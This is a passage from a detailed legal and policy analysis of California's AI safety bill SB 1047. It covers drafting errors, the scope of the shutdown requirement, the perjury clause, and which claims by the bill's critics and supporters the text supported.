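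The reassurance fitted the 5 June text much better, because that version had no separate route to coverage through fine-tuning. After August, an accurate short version would have been "$100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune", which is how Brookings described the thresholds.

### The derivative that had to cost more than $10 million

When the legislature added the $10 million floor to the definition of a covered model, where it belonged, it also put the same words in the definition of a fine-tuned derivative, where they made little sense. In the enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million.

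Read literally, this left a hole where most fine-tuned models would have been:

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOPs or more | New covered model | Neither |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 FLOPs | Derivative | Neither |

The smaller firm's $7.5 million model falls in the bottom right corner. At 75 cents per 10^18 FLOPs, only fine-tuning that used between about 1.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOPs would have produced a derivative under this clause. If the price had fallen below 33 cents, no fine-tuning run could have met both conditions.

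This was almost certainly a drafting error. A model becomes a new covered model if it passes both tests, so it should remain a derivative if it fails either one. The drafters needed to write "or" and reverse the price condition, but they copied the condition unchanged. They also copied the phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer", although the person doing this amount of fine-tuning was not a developer under the bill.

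The literal reading also defeats the purpose. According to Brookings, determined people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Read literally, the original developer's duties about derivatives would have covered a $15 million fine-tuning project but not this removal of safeguards. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, defined a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Calvin presented the floor as protection for people who fine-tune models, and nothing in his account suggests that it was also meant to release the original developers from their duties.

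The California Legislature had the clause in print by 22 August, and both houses passed it without correcting it. Davis Wright Tremaine repeated the two conditions together in September. The legal blog Inside Global Tech reversed the compute limit, reporting that fine-tuned derivatives needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and more than $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. Zvi Mowshowitz read the bill as its drafters probably intended, writing that a fine-tuned model had to reach the compute threshold to stop being a derivative. These accounts cannot all be right, but the bill's critics and supporters were arguing about other clauses.

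A court would probably have corrected the error. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the California Supreme Court considered a ballot measure that defined insanity with an "and" where the traditional test had an "or". It concluded that the drafters had made a mistake and read the word as "or". The case for correcting SB 1047 would have been similar, although a defendant facing penalties could have argued that it was entitled to rely on the literal wording.

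Even without a correction, the gap was smaller than it looks. A copy "combined with other software" was a derivative regardless of cost, and almost any fine-tuned model in a working product would qualify. The testing protocol had to assess the risks of post-training modifications, which included fine-tuning at any cost. The original developer was also forbidden to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling a critical harm, so it could not have ignored cheap fine-tuning just because the result was not formally a derivative.

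### Would the bill have deterred open-weight release?

CalChamber told the Assembly committee in June that developers might be liable for uses they could not control, and that this would make it harder for them to release open-source models. It wanted the user who intended harm to be liable, instead of liability "automatically defaulting to the developer". But the bill would not have made developers automatically liable, because the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties, and someone else's crime would not have proved that by itself.

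The rest of the complaint was stronger, because the most important duties at release also covered derivatives the developer did not control. Under the enrolled text, the developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause or materially enable a critical harm, and that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. It could not release the model if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. Several other duties, including those on cybersecurity, incident reports and shutdown, covered only derivatives the developer controlled. Commenting on an earlier version in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz accepted that nobody could shut down a model once others held its weights, and said the bill made an exception for that reason.

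Those duties were harder for an open-weight developer to meet. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers fine-tune the model, refuse dangerous requests and withdraw access. Once a developer publishes the weights, it has to rely on precautions it took beforehand, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It would have had to assume that some users would remove the model's refusals, because doing so was so cheap.

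The original developer would also have had to consider much larger changes. Committee staff wrote in June that it was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of its model through fine-tuning of up to nearly a third of the original compute, and that it was "not clear that this is possible". The fraction is right only for the smallest covered models, and "guaranteeing" overstated the standard, as it did when critics used the word. But the practical doubt was sound. Testing one fine-tuning run of the maximum size would have cost the developer $22.5 million, or 15 percent of the model's original training cost, and other people could fine-tune the model in countless other ways. The bill required reasonable care, so a developer could have tested a sample of cheaper modifications and argued that this was enough, but it would not have known whether a court agreed until something had gone wrong.

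Supporters had two answers. One was the August exclusion for harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's model. If equally capable weights were already public, a developer that published another set would have had a good defence. The first company to publish weights at a new level of ability would not have had that defence, so the deterrent would have been strongest for the most advanced open models.

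Brookings gave the other answer. It accepted that the bill made open release harder if a jury would find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but said this mattered only where existing tort law did not already require similar care. This argument is fair on the standard of care but less convincing on enforcement. Tort claims usually require an injured person to prove a loss. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction over an imminent threat before anyone was hurt, and would have exposed the developer in the example to a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation.

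The claim that SB 1047 would deter open-weight release was therefore a defensible prediction for covered models that might become dangerous after fine-tuning, and for those whose developers could not tell whether they would. Preventing the release of the dangerous ones was part of the bill's purpose. The claim was unsupported for open-weight models in general, since the bill did not apply to models below the thresholds and allowed developers to publish covered models that posed no unreasonable risk. A developer that remained unsure could have used its licence to forbid misuse but not to escape liability, because the enrolled text voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access to the model.

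## Did the shutdown rule reach models already released to the public?

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Whether SB 1047 required the developer to be able to shut down other people's copies depended on the version of the bill. For the text that stood between 20 June and the August amendments, the better answer was no, but competent readers could honestly disagree because the drafters had put a crucial limit on one item in a list and left it off the item above.

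The answer mattered because no developer could have met a duty to shut down copies held by strangers. A developer could build a remote off switch into the software it distributes with the weights, but users could run the weights with different software. Because the shutdown capability had to be in place before training began, a duty covering those copies would have effectively banned developers from publishing the weights of any covered model that did not qualify for the spring exemption.

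### Which "person"?

The February text of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It did not specify which person, and elsewhere the bill defined a person as an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental group. Read literally, the bill required a developer to be able to stop the model on almost every private computer that held a copy.

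Supporters could reply that "a person" meant whoever was carrying out the shutdown. That reading is probably right, because every private computer is in somebody's possession, and if "a person" meant anyone, the limit excluded little except government machines. But a critic who read it that way was giving the words their ordinary meaning.

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with a "nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". A nonderivative model developer was, in effect, the company that had trained the original model. Including cluster operators created a new difficulty, because companies that download a model often run it on rented machines in large data centres. A cluster operator possessed those copies, so the original developer arguably had to be able to shut them down.

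A new exception covered most of these copies. A full shutdown no longer included stopping a model that someone had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. Open-weight licences usually meet both conditions, since anyone who accepts the terms can download the model. MultiState described the exception as a response to open-source supporters, who had worried that only closed models could comply.

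The exception worked less well in unusual cases. Meta publishes its Llama models on standard terms, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for a licence that Meta can refuse. If Llama had been a covered model, those companies' copies would have fallen outside the exception. People also accept standard terms when they sign up for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, so on a literal reading the exception might have covered that service too, even though it was the easiest for the developer to switch off.

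The exclusions were hard to interpret, but they were sufficient for an ordinary open-weight release. CalChamber called them "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient" in a letter quoted by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Two readings of one list

The committee's staff responded by replacing the whole definition, including the licence exception. From 20 June, a full shutdown meant "the cessation of operation of any of the following":

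- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

Unmodified copies still counted as derivatives. For example, if a company trained a covered model and published the weights, a copy that a student downloaded and ran on a university's computers would be a derivative.

On the narrow reading, the company does not need to be able to stop the student's copy:

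1. The student has an unmodified copy of a covered model.
2. An unmodified copy is a derivative.
3. Derivatives are part of a full shutdown only if a developer controls them.
4. The company does not control the student's copy, so the duty does not extend to it.

"A covered model" then means only the original on the company's own machines.

On the broad reading, the company does need to be able to stop it:

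1. A model is covered because of the computing power and money spent on training it, wherever it now runs.
2. The student's copy has the same weights from the same training run, so it is a covered model as well as a derivative.
3. The list includes "a covered model" without mentioning control.
4. Each item on the list is enough by itself, so it makes no difference that the copy falls outside the item on derivatives.

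Each reading has a standard rule of interpretation to support it. The broad reading is supported by courts' usual presumption that when a legislature limits one item in a list but not the item next to it, it intended the difference. The Attorney General could also have cited the instruction to construe the act liberally.

Courts also avoid readings that make some of a law's words redundant, which favours the narrow reading. If "a covered model" includes every downloaded copy, it includes the unmodified copies that the words "controlled by a developer" were meant to exclude. Under that broad reading, the company might also have had to be able to shut down the student's untouched copy, but not the same copy after the student had connected it to a search engine.

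The committee's explanation also supports the narrow reading. Staff wrote that the amendments would exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. They added that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware used to train or run a model, rather than the model itself, which a company can do only with its own servers.

A court would therefore probably have chosen the narrow reading, but this would have given only limited reassurance to a company deciding whether to spend $100 million on a model it intended to publish.

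| Text in print (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Did it include a stranger's downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 4 June | All copies on devices in the control "of a person" | Literally yes; no if "a person" meant the one shutting the model down |
| 5 to 19 June | All copies on devices held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences | Not under an ordinary open-weight licence |
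| 20 June until the August amendments | "A covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Unclear; probably not |
| Enrolled text | Covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | No |

### Was it "crystal clear"?

Supporters described the narrow reading as if it were the only one. In the 18 June analysis, the committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". That was a defensible account of the amendments the staff were proposing, but the amendments' wording did not justify so much confidence.

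The startup accelerator Y Combinator had suggested that the kill switch and the safety evaluations could amount to a de facto ban on open-source development. Wiener responded in a letter of 1 July to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that the shutdown rule applied only to models within the developer's control, and that this had always been his intent. He added that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the rule stopped applying once a model left the developer's possession.

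Wiener's reading was the better one, but the text was not crystal clear. For an ordinary open-weight release, it was arguably less clear than the 5 June version, because the legislature had since deleted the exception that directly addressed the point. Wiener also wrote that "we believe" the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. The February wording makes that doubtful, though he presented it as a belief.

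Andreessen Horowitz answered on 2 August that Wiener's account was "not accurate". The firm said the requirement applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not", and that only derivatives had to be under a developer's control for it to apply. This broad reading was defensible, but the firm was as overconfident as Wiener. The narrow reading depends on the fact that an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The firm did not mention this in the passage, although it had quoted another part of the same definition earlier in the letter.

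The firm then made the weaker claim that "all models" would need a kill switch in practice, because developers could not know before training whether a model would be covered. But coverage depended on computing power and its cost, which developers budget for in advance. A company planning a $5 million training run would have known that its model was not covered. The argument works only for projects close to the thresholds, because those projects might grow past them during training.

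The firm also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches, much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That risk would be serious if developers had to install remote switches on other people's machines, but much smaller if they only had to be able to turn off their own servers, as any operator already can. An unnecessary shutdown could still do damage where hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The enrolled bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown.

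### Fei-Fei Li and the programs that people download

Li brought the dispute to a wider audience four days after the firm's letter. She wrote that the bill required "all models over a certain threshold" to include a kill switch, a way to shut the program down at any time. She argued that developers would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared that programs they "download and build on will be deleted", and that the rule would "devastate" the open-source community. She expected it to hold back students and academic researchers too, because they depend on open-weight models.

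The July text supports some of her article's claims better than others. On the broad reading, the rule extended to covered models that people had downloaded. Her claim about programs that people "build on" is harder to defend, because a modified download was a derivative, and the text explicitly limited the rule's coverage of derivatives to those "controlled by a developer".

The definition of a full shutdown required only that the model stop operating, not that it be deleted. Li may have been thinking of a different clause that would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order the deletion of a covered model and its weights if the developer's violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Such an order would have been directed at whoever was responsible for the violation, not at everyone with a copy. No existing model was covered, so the rule could have affected students only through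 future models.

Two other AI researchers answered her before the August amendments were in print. Marcus gave the narrow reading with appropriate caution, writing that, "as I understand the latest version", the requirement did not apply to open-source models outside the original developer's control. Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, a Fortune commentary that Wiener's office helped to place, treated the limit as settled and said it was meant to let open-source developers comply. He was probably right about the purpose, but the drafters had not yet written the limit into the item on covered models.

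### Brookings's verdict

Brookings listed the scope of the kill switch among the four most significant subjects of misrepresentation, but found it "more ambiguous" whether Li had misrepresented the bill. It accepted that the tension between the unqualified words "a covered model" and the limit on derivatives, a term that included unmodified copies, could have caused confusion.

That verdict is right about the claim Brookings considered, that the rule would kill open-source AI because developers cannot control models after release. Li instead made a weaker argument, that programmers would fear losing the programs they had downloaded. The bill's text gave less support to that fear.

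Brookings was wrong to say that the earlier versions had "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model. For the first four months, the definition referred to devices controlled by "a person" and did not mention the developer. The June text then added cluster operators. Critics who raised the problem in the spring therefore had at least as much basis in the text as Li had in August.

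### Four words in August

In August the legislature settled the main question by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model", which gave both items the same limit. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the shutdown requirement did not apply to other people's copies of published weights because the developer does not control them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener cited amendments like this as a response to the open-source community's concerns.

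In the enrolled text, the legislature also corrected the definition of a full shutdown from stopping "any" of the three items to stopping "all" of them. Under the earlier wording, in place since 20 June, a developer that could halt training but not a finished model might have claimed to have the required capability.

The bill's wording left some smaller uncertainties. The limit referred to "a developer", so if one developer of covered models downloaded another's weights, the copy was literally under the control of "a developer". A court was very unlikely to require the original developer to be able to switch off a competitor's computers, but writing "the developer" would have avoided the question. The bill also did not define control. If a developer licensed its weights to a cloud company under a contract that let the developer order the model offline, it would probably control that copy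 without possessing it.

### What a developer still had to do before release

After August, a developer could publish a covered model without being able to recall it, but still could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The lack of an off switch could affect whether the risk was unreasonable.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed, and each month of availability brings a 2 percent chance of a single attack costing $500 million. If the developer keeps the weights private, discovers the problem after a month and switches the model off, the expected loss is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million. If it had published the weights and people had used them for two years, the chance of an attack would be 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38 percent, and the expected loss about $192 million. A careful developer might therefore offer a model through its own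 website but not publish the weights, or test for longer before publishing them.

Some supporters acknowledged this burden. Bengio wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would take more than "a trivial box-checking exercise" such as forbidding illegal activity in the terms of service. He cited an open-source model that people were already using to generate child pornography. Its developer's terms prohibited this, but nobody could withdraw the model.

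In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said open-source companies would find it essentially impossible to track changes to their code and make sure an "off switch" worked. He accepted that the bill's authors had reduced the harm to open source, but still expected compliance to be a significant burden. The final text did not require an off switch for copies outside the developer's control, so the off switch was no longer a good reason to expect that burden. The difficulty of tracking changes was a better reason, because the developer still had to plan for changes before release.

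## Which claims had no support in the text, and is there evidence of bad faith?

On 21 June 2024 Y Combinator released a letter against SB 1047 signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups. They argued that a penalty of perjury would expose people who write AI software to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). No version of the bill supported this claim. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter, that day reported the letter and Wiener's answer: "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison."

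### What the perjury clause punished

The amendments printed a day before the letter required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety duties. Developers had to file one certificate within 30 days of first releasing a model. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign another every year while the model was in use. According to the text that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attached to their June analysis, the annual certificate also had to cover the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent them, and how the officer had checked compliance.

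In California, people commit perjury if they wilfully state something material that they know is false, and they can go to prison for up to four years. The crime depends on what an officer knew when signing, not on what users later did with the model. Suppose an officer truthfully reports in January that tests found little risk of a model helping with a cyberattack, and in June a gang uses it to black out a city. She did not commit perjury, even though her forecast was wrong. If the tests had instead produced a working attack plan and she certified that they had found nothing, she would have committed perjury even if nobody ever misused the model.

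Y Combinator may have reasoned that if a developer failed to anticipate misuse, it had not complied with the bill, so its certificate would be false. But a false certificate is perjury only if the person signing it knew it was false.

California's Penal Code complicates this slightly, because it treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who flatly declared a model harmless without knowing whether it was would have taken a legal risk. But in the certificate she would have given an assessment, which she could have qualified, and under the state's standard jury instructions an honest but mistaken belief is a defence.

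Until 20 June the bill also excused good-faith errors about the limited duty exemption, but that provision would not have helped much. Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, the developer had to report its mistake within 30 days of finishing training, and misuse by customers would usually be discovered later. The provision also did not cover the annual certificate. The legislature deleted both the provision and the exemption the day before Y Combinator's letter. The definition of perjury, which the bill never changed, was the main protection for honest developers.

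Wiener's first answer was also too sweeping, because an officer who lied in a certificate could have gone to prison. In his 1 July letter, he described the law more accurately: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury."

The National Venture Capital Association was more careful than Y Combinator. Its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned of "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities", which is accurate if the misrepresentation is deliberate. Brookings quoted a more extreme claim, that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The Division could have reviewed certificates and advised the Attorney General, but the bill gave it no power to arrest or prosecute anyone.

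### Could the clause have chilled honest developers?

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument against the perjury clause. The firm accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected that officers would have to swear to things nobody could measure precisely, such as the magnitude of possible harms. They would also have to decide which risks to mention and how to describe them. It argued that their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount.

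This prediction requires only that honest officers worry about an investigation, not that they be convicted. Any of California's 58 county district attorneys can charge perjury, so developers could not have relied on the Attorney General's restraint. Brookings reported a similar worry about ambitious prosecutors. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* is an article by a critic who had read the bill and found it "ambiguous and very hard to follow". The article also accepted that perjury requires an intent to lie, but still said the certificate "feels like a huge personal risk".

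However, chief executives of public companies continue to certify their financial reports even though knowingly certifying a false one is a federal crime. They have detailed accounting standards to follow, though, and nothing comparable existed for the risks of an AI model.

Andreessen Horowitz overstated parts of its case. It wrote that officers might face criminal liability for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood", but leaving out a remote risk after an honest judgement is not a knowing falsehood. It also complained that developers would have to certify risks before their products were commercially available. That was true of the certificate for the limited duty exemption, which a developer could file before training, but that certificate had been removed from the bill on 20 June. The two remaining certificates applied to models already in use or newly released.

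The claim that the clause would make honest developers overcautious was still a defensible prediction. In August the legislature replaced the certificate with a "statement of compliance" that carried no perjury penalty. Calvin wrote that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability" and that false statements would fall under existing law on documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings said the change might make little practical difference because perjury convictions are rare.

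### Did the bill cover ordinary software?

Y Combinator also wrote that the label "frontier model" could plausibly cover the software that ranks Google's search results or recommends posts on social media, and that courts could easily extend the bill to "even pedestrian software".

The claim has some basis in the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence, which included any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Search engines and spam filters arguably fit that definition. Andreessen Horowitz criticised it in August, pointing out that the bill did not define "outputs", "influence" or "environments".

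But meeting that definition created no duties by itself. A model also had to pass the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and no existing model had done so. Even the spring benchmark test would not have covered a typical search algorithm, because it compared models with leading general-purpose ones. The bill could have applied to a future search engine built on a covered model, but only because of that model. The bill did not say whether a company that retrains a recommendation system every day had to add the training runs together, and that omission might eventually have mattered for a few very large companies. Y Combinator did not make that argument, and its claim about existing software was unsupported.

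Wiener's correction also contained a mistake. He wrote that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model", but the term appeared in the name of the Frontier Model Division, and the bill's title referred to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models". He could have correctly said that no duty in the bill depended on the term.

### Did the bill apply only to companies in California?

In its letter, Y Combinator also claimed that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", and predicted that this would give companies a massive incentive to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work".

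The text did not support either description. It defined a developer as a person that trains a covered model, and a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Neither definition mentioned a location, so nothing in the bill "as written" exempted companies outside California. Wiener compared the bill to the state's main privacy law, which defines a covered business partly as one that "does business in the State of California", but the bill's definitions had no such wording.

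Andreessen Horowitz noticed the omission and argued in its August letter that the bill had no "nexus", or required connection, with California, and that courts presume state laws do not apply to conduct beyond the state's borders. It concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state.

The first part of this argument is right, but the conclusion goes too far. The presumption concerns where the regulated conduct takes place, not where a company has its headquarters. If a company in Texas offered a covered model to Californians, a court could easily have treated the release as conduct in California and applied the rules on release. The duties before training are harder to apply, because the company might have done all the training in Texas. The bill probably would not have applied at all to a developer with no customers, staff or computers in California. The firm could therefore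 have defended the narrower claim that training elsewhere might avoid some of the duties. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce, but that argument would be weaker if developers could escape the bill by leaving the state.

Supporters repeated their version after the firm had challenged it. On 11 August, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the duties depended on "doing business in California". Later that month, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill would apply to "all companies doing business in California". The California Legislature's enrolled text still contained no such words in either definition.

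Wiener and Gandhi repeated the claim after it had been corrected, but that does not prove bad faith. A court would probably have applied much of the bill to companies that sold to Californians, so the claim was reasonable as a prediction. However, they presented it as a rule already in the text.

### When could the Attorney General sue?

Wiener made a more serious mistake in his letter of 1 July, which he wrote to correct other people's inaccuracies. He told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to test its model or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

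The text in print did not support this. According to the committee staff's summary of the June amendments, the Attorney General could seek court orders and damages for harm or an imminent risk to public safety. An imminent risk comes before a catastrophe, so the statement was wrong even about these remedies. The Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and the summary did not list harm or imminent risk as a requirement for that penalty. A company that spent $150 million on a model and never wrote a safety protocol could have faced a penalty of $15 million even if the model had harmed nobody.

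Other supporters later described the enforcement clause correctly. Calvin wrote that, because of the August amendments, developers could "now" face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Brookings called this the most significant amendment and confirmed that the Attorney General could previously have sued over careless safety practices before any harm occurred. Even the final text allowed penalties without a catastrophe if there was an imminent threat.

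Goldman (2024) quoted Wiener's version in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, a Fortune article of 15 July, without checking it against the bill. The article brought that version to a wider audience and would have wrongly reassured readers worried about enforcement.

Wiener's claim was unsupported, but there is no good evidence that he knew it. He is a lawyer and had written the bill, so he had better access to the text than any of his critics. On access alone, the case for dishonesty would be stronger against him than against Y Combinator, but there are innocent explanations. He had recently promised to restructure the enforcement provisions with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, and may have described the result he expected. He may also have confused the limits on court orders with the rules on penalties. Andreessen Horowitz complained about the size of the penalties in its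 reply but did not point out that they could apply without a catastrophe, so that letter gave him no specific correction to ignore.

### How could honest critics have got the bill wrong?

A careful reader of the bill could still have misunderstood the perjury clause. California bills begin with a digest, an official summary by the legislature's lawyers. In the 5 June version, the digest described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury". This is routine language for any bill that requires a new document under penalty of perjury, but a founder without legal training might reasonably have taken it to mean that the bill changed what counts as perjury.

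Other errors came from old versions of the bill. NVCA's August letter quoted penalties based on the cost "to develop the covered model", excluding labour. By then the legislature had changed the basis to the cost of computing power, as Andreessen Horowitz correctly reported that month.

Eight Democratic members of Congress made a similar mistake in a letter to Governor Newsom dated 15 August. Lovely quoted them as claiming that the bill required firms to "adhere to voluntary guidance" from NIST that did not yet exist, and accused them of having "joined in on the lies". Gandhi also called the claim false. It was out of date but had once been largely right. The 5 June text required developers without the exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which it defined to include guidance from NIST. On 20 June the legislature weakened this to a duty to consider such guidance. Gandhi also disputed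 that the guidance did not exist, saying that NIST had published some in July. Wiener had been more cautious, telling Lofgren that NIST had issued a detailed draft but no final version.

People also copied claims from one another. Gardiner and Korte wrote that the jail argument had been "parroted across the internet" by the time they reported it. The Chamber of Progress supported its perjury claim with an article in which Dean Ball imagined an attacker using a chatbot to write a phishing email and warned that the developer "might be investigated for perjury". Lovely's article describes a longer chain in which Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li and the eight members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members. An error can spread this way without anyone lying, though each of them could have checked the bill.

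Distrust of officials explains some of the remaining predictions. Daniel Jeffries, the chief executive of an AI startup, told Goldman that he had read every version of the bill. He still objected to the perjury penalty and to vague standards, and warned that "rules can change overnight". He was partly right, since the Frontier Model Division could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027. People who expect officials to use every power aggressively will see more danger in the same bill. They can honestly predict that a prosecutor would abuse a perjury clause, but that does not justify telling founders that failing to foresee misuse would be a crime.

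### What did the three organisations know?

The bill's text was public, and everyone in this dispute could also have asked its author, Scott Wiener. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, published on 20 May, Wiener (2024) invited feedback and said he was planning a town hall. Access shows that a speaker could have known the truth, but evidence that the speaker received legal advice, was specifically corrected or later repeated the claim is more useful for judging bad faith.

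| Date | Event | Relevance to intent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz publishes the interview with Midha, who claims developers must "prove" that nobody could misuse their models | The bill had ruled out any need for certainty two weeks earlier |
| 21 June 2024 | Y Combinator releases its letter, and Wiener denies the jail claim | The denial is public but gives little legal detail |
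| 1 July 2024 | Wiener writes to both firms | He explains perjury but does not mention the "prove" claim |
| 2 August 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz replies | Its chief legal officer quotes the clause on certainty and accepts that perjury requires knowledge |
| 19 August 2024 | The legislature prints the bill without the perjury penalty | Warnings about perjury are now out of date |
| November 2024 | The Chamber of Progress page still warns of perjury | The veto has already ended the campaign |
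| September 2026 | The interview with Midha is still online with the "prove" claim | The firm has left it uncorrected for more than two years |

The jail claim in Y Combinator's letter was unsupported and irresponsible, but the evidence is too thin to show that Y Combinator knew it was false. Wiener wrote that it was among the first organisations he had consulted, in 2023, so it had plenty of opportunity to understand the bill. But its head of public policy said the letter had come together in less than 48 hours, which makes carelessness a plausible explanation. The letter was addressed to the chairs of two Assembly committees, whose staff knew the bill well and were unlikely to be fooled. Brookings and Lovely's article both criticise Y Combinator for the claim, but neither cites the company repeating it after Wiener's detailed correction.

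The Chamber of Progress knew about the dispute. On its campaign page, it wrote that the text was clear "despite complaints from Sen. Wiener that SB 1047 doesn't threaten prison", and quoted the words "under penalty of perjury". Until August that was a fair reply to his sweeping denial. But the Chamber also warned that developers who failed to imagine every harmful use could be "charged with perjury", which the text did not support. Wiener made his public denial on 21 June, yet the page that responded to it still quoted wording about hazardous capabilities that the legislature had deleted the day before. The Chamber had apparently added an answer to Wiener without checking the rest of the page against the new text, which is good evidence of carelessness. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether the Chamber wrote the perjury warning before or after his letter of 1 July. The page was still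 online in November, but this adds little to the evidence because organisations often abandon campaign pages once a campaign is over.

Andreessen Horowitz had the most resources and left the clearest record. According to Lovely's article, it had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The introduction to the June interview correctly tied jail to "misrepresenting a model's capabilities". Further down, Midha objected to "criminal liability on model developers when downstream users do something bad". The firm therefore published an accurate account and an inaccurate one on the same page.

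Lovely's article also criticised the interview's statement that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" for omitting that only liars faced criminal liability. That statement was true but incomplete, whereas the "prove" claim was false, and by 2 August the firm's chief legal officer had quoted the sentence that contradicted it. His knowledge in August does not establish what Midha knew in June. Publishers seldom revise old interviews, but this one urged readers to phone their Assembly members before the August vote, so the false claim was still part of an active campaign when the officer wrote. The firm had nearly four weeks to correct it before the Assembly voted on 28 August.

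This is the best evidence that any of the three organisations was indifferent to the truth, but it does not prove that anyone at the firm meant to deceive. Leaving a claim online is weaker evidence than making it again. The interview was on the firm's main website, so it does not show whether a separate campaign site still made the claim after 2 August.

Lovely goes further, calling some of the firm's claims "outright lies", and cites the firm's 2023 statement to President Biden that the "black box" nature of AI models had been resolved. Martin Casado, one of the firm's general partners, later retracted this claim but kept it pinned to his Twitter timeline. This suggests Casado was slow to correct a known error, but it concerns a different subject and is little evidence of what Midha believed. Neither the firm nor Casado responded to a request for comment on the article.

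### Reactions to the August amendments

The August amendments addressed several of the most disputed complaints, but many critics were not satisfied. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, quoted Casado as writing that the changes "are window dressing" and did not deal with the real criticisms. He was probably reacting to a summary, because the amended text was printed only on 19 August and SC Media quoted him before a vote that could have come as early as 20 August.

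The eight members of Congress dated their letter 15 August, the day the sponsors announced the amendments, so they were almost certainly writing about the July text, though they are sometimes counted among those who rejected the amendments. SC Media reported that they thought the bill neglected misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes, and that its requirements were "premature" because there was no standard way to test models. They also saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Apart from the error about NIST, their objections were mostly disagreements over policy. Gandhi described the errors in the letter as "intentional or unintentional" echoes of industry talking points, which left the question of bad faith open.

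Others objected to the new wording. Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked who would decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care: "A government board?" Under the bill, a court would have decided in a case brought by the Attorney General. The question was still understandable, because the amendments had kept and enlarged the Board of Frontier Models. However, that board's job was to oversee regulations and guidance.

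Casado's phrase "window dressing" is an opinion that the bill's text cannot disprove, but it is hard to reconcile with Andreessen Horowitz's letter from earlier that month. The firm had urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the perjury provision, and he removed it. It had also complained that "reasonable assurance" was undefined, and the legislature replaced the term. Casado's remark makes more sense if it reflects the firm's underlying position. In June Midha had said there should be "zero liability at the model layer", a demand that no rewording of a bill that regulated models could have satisfied.

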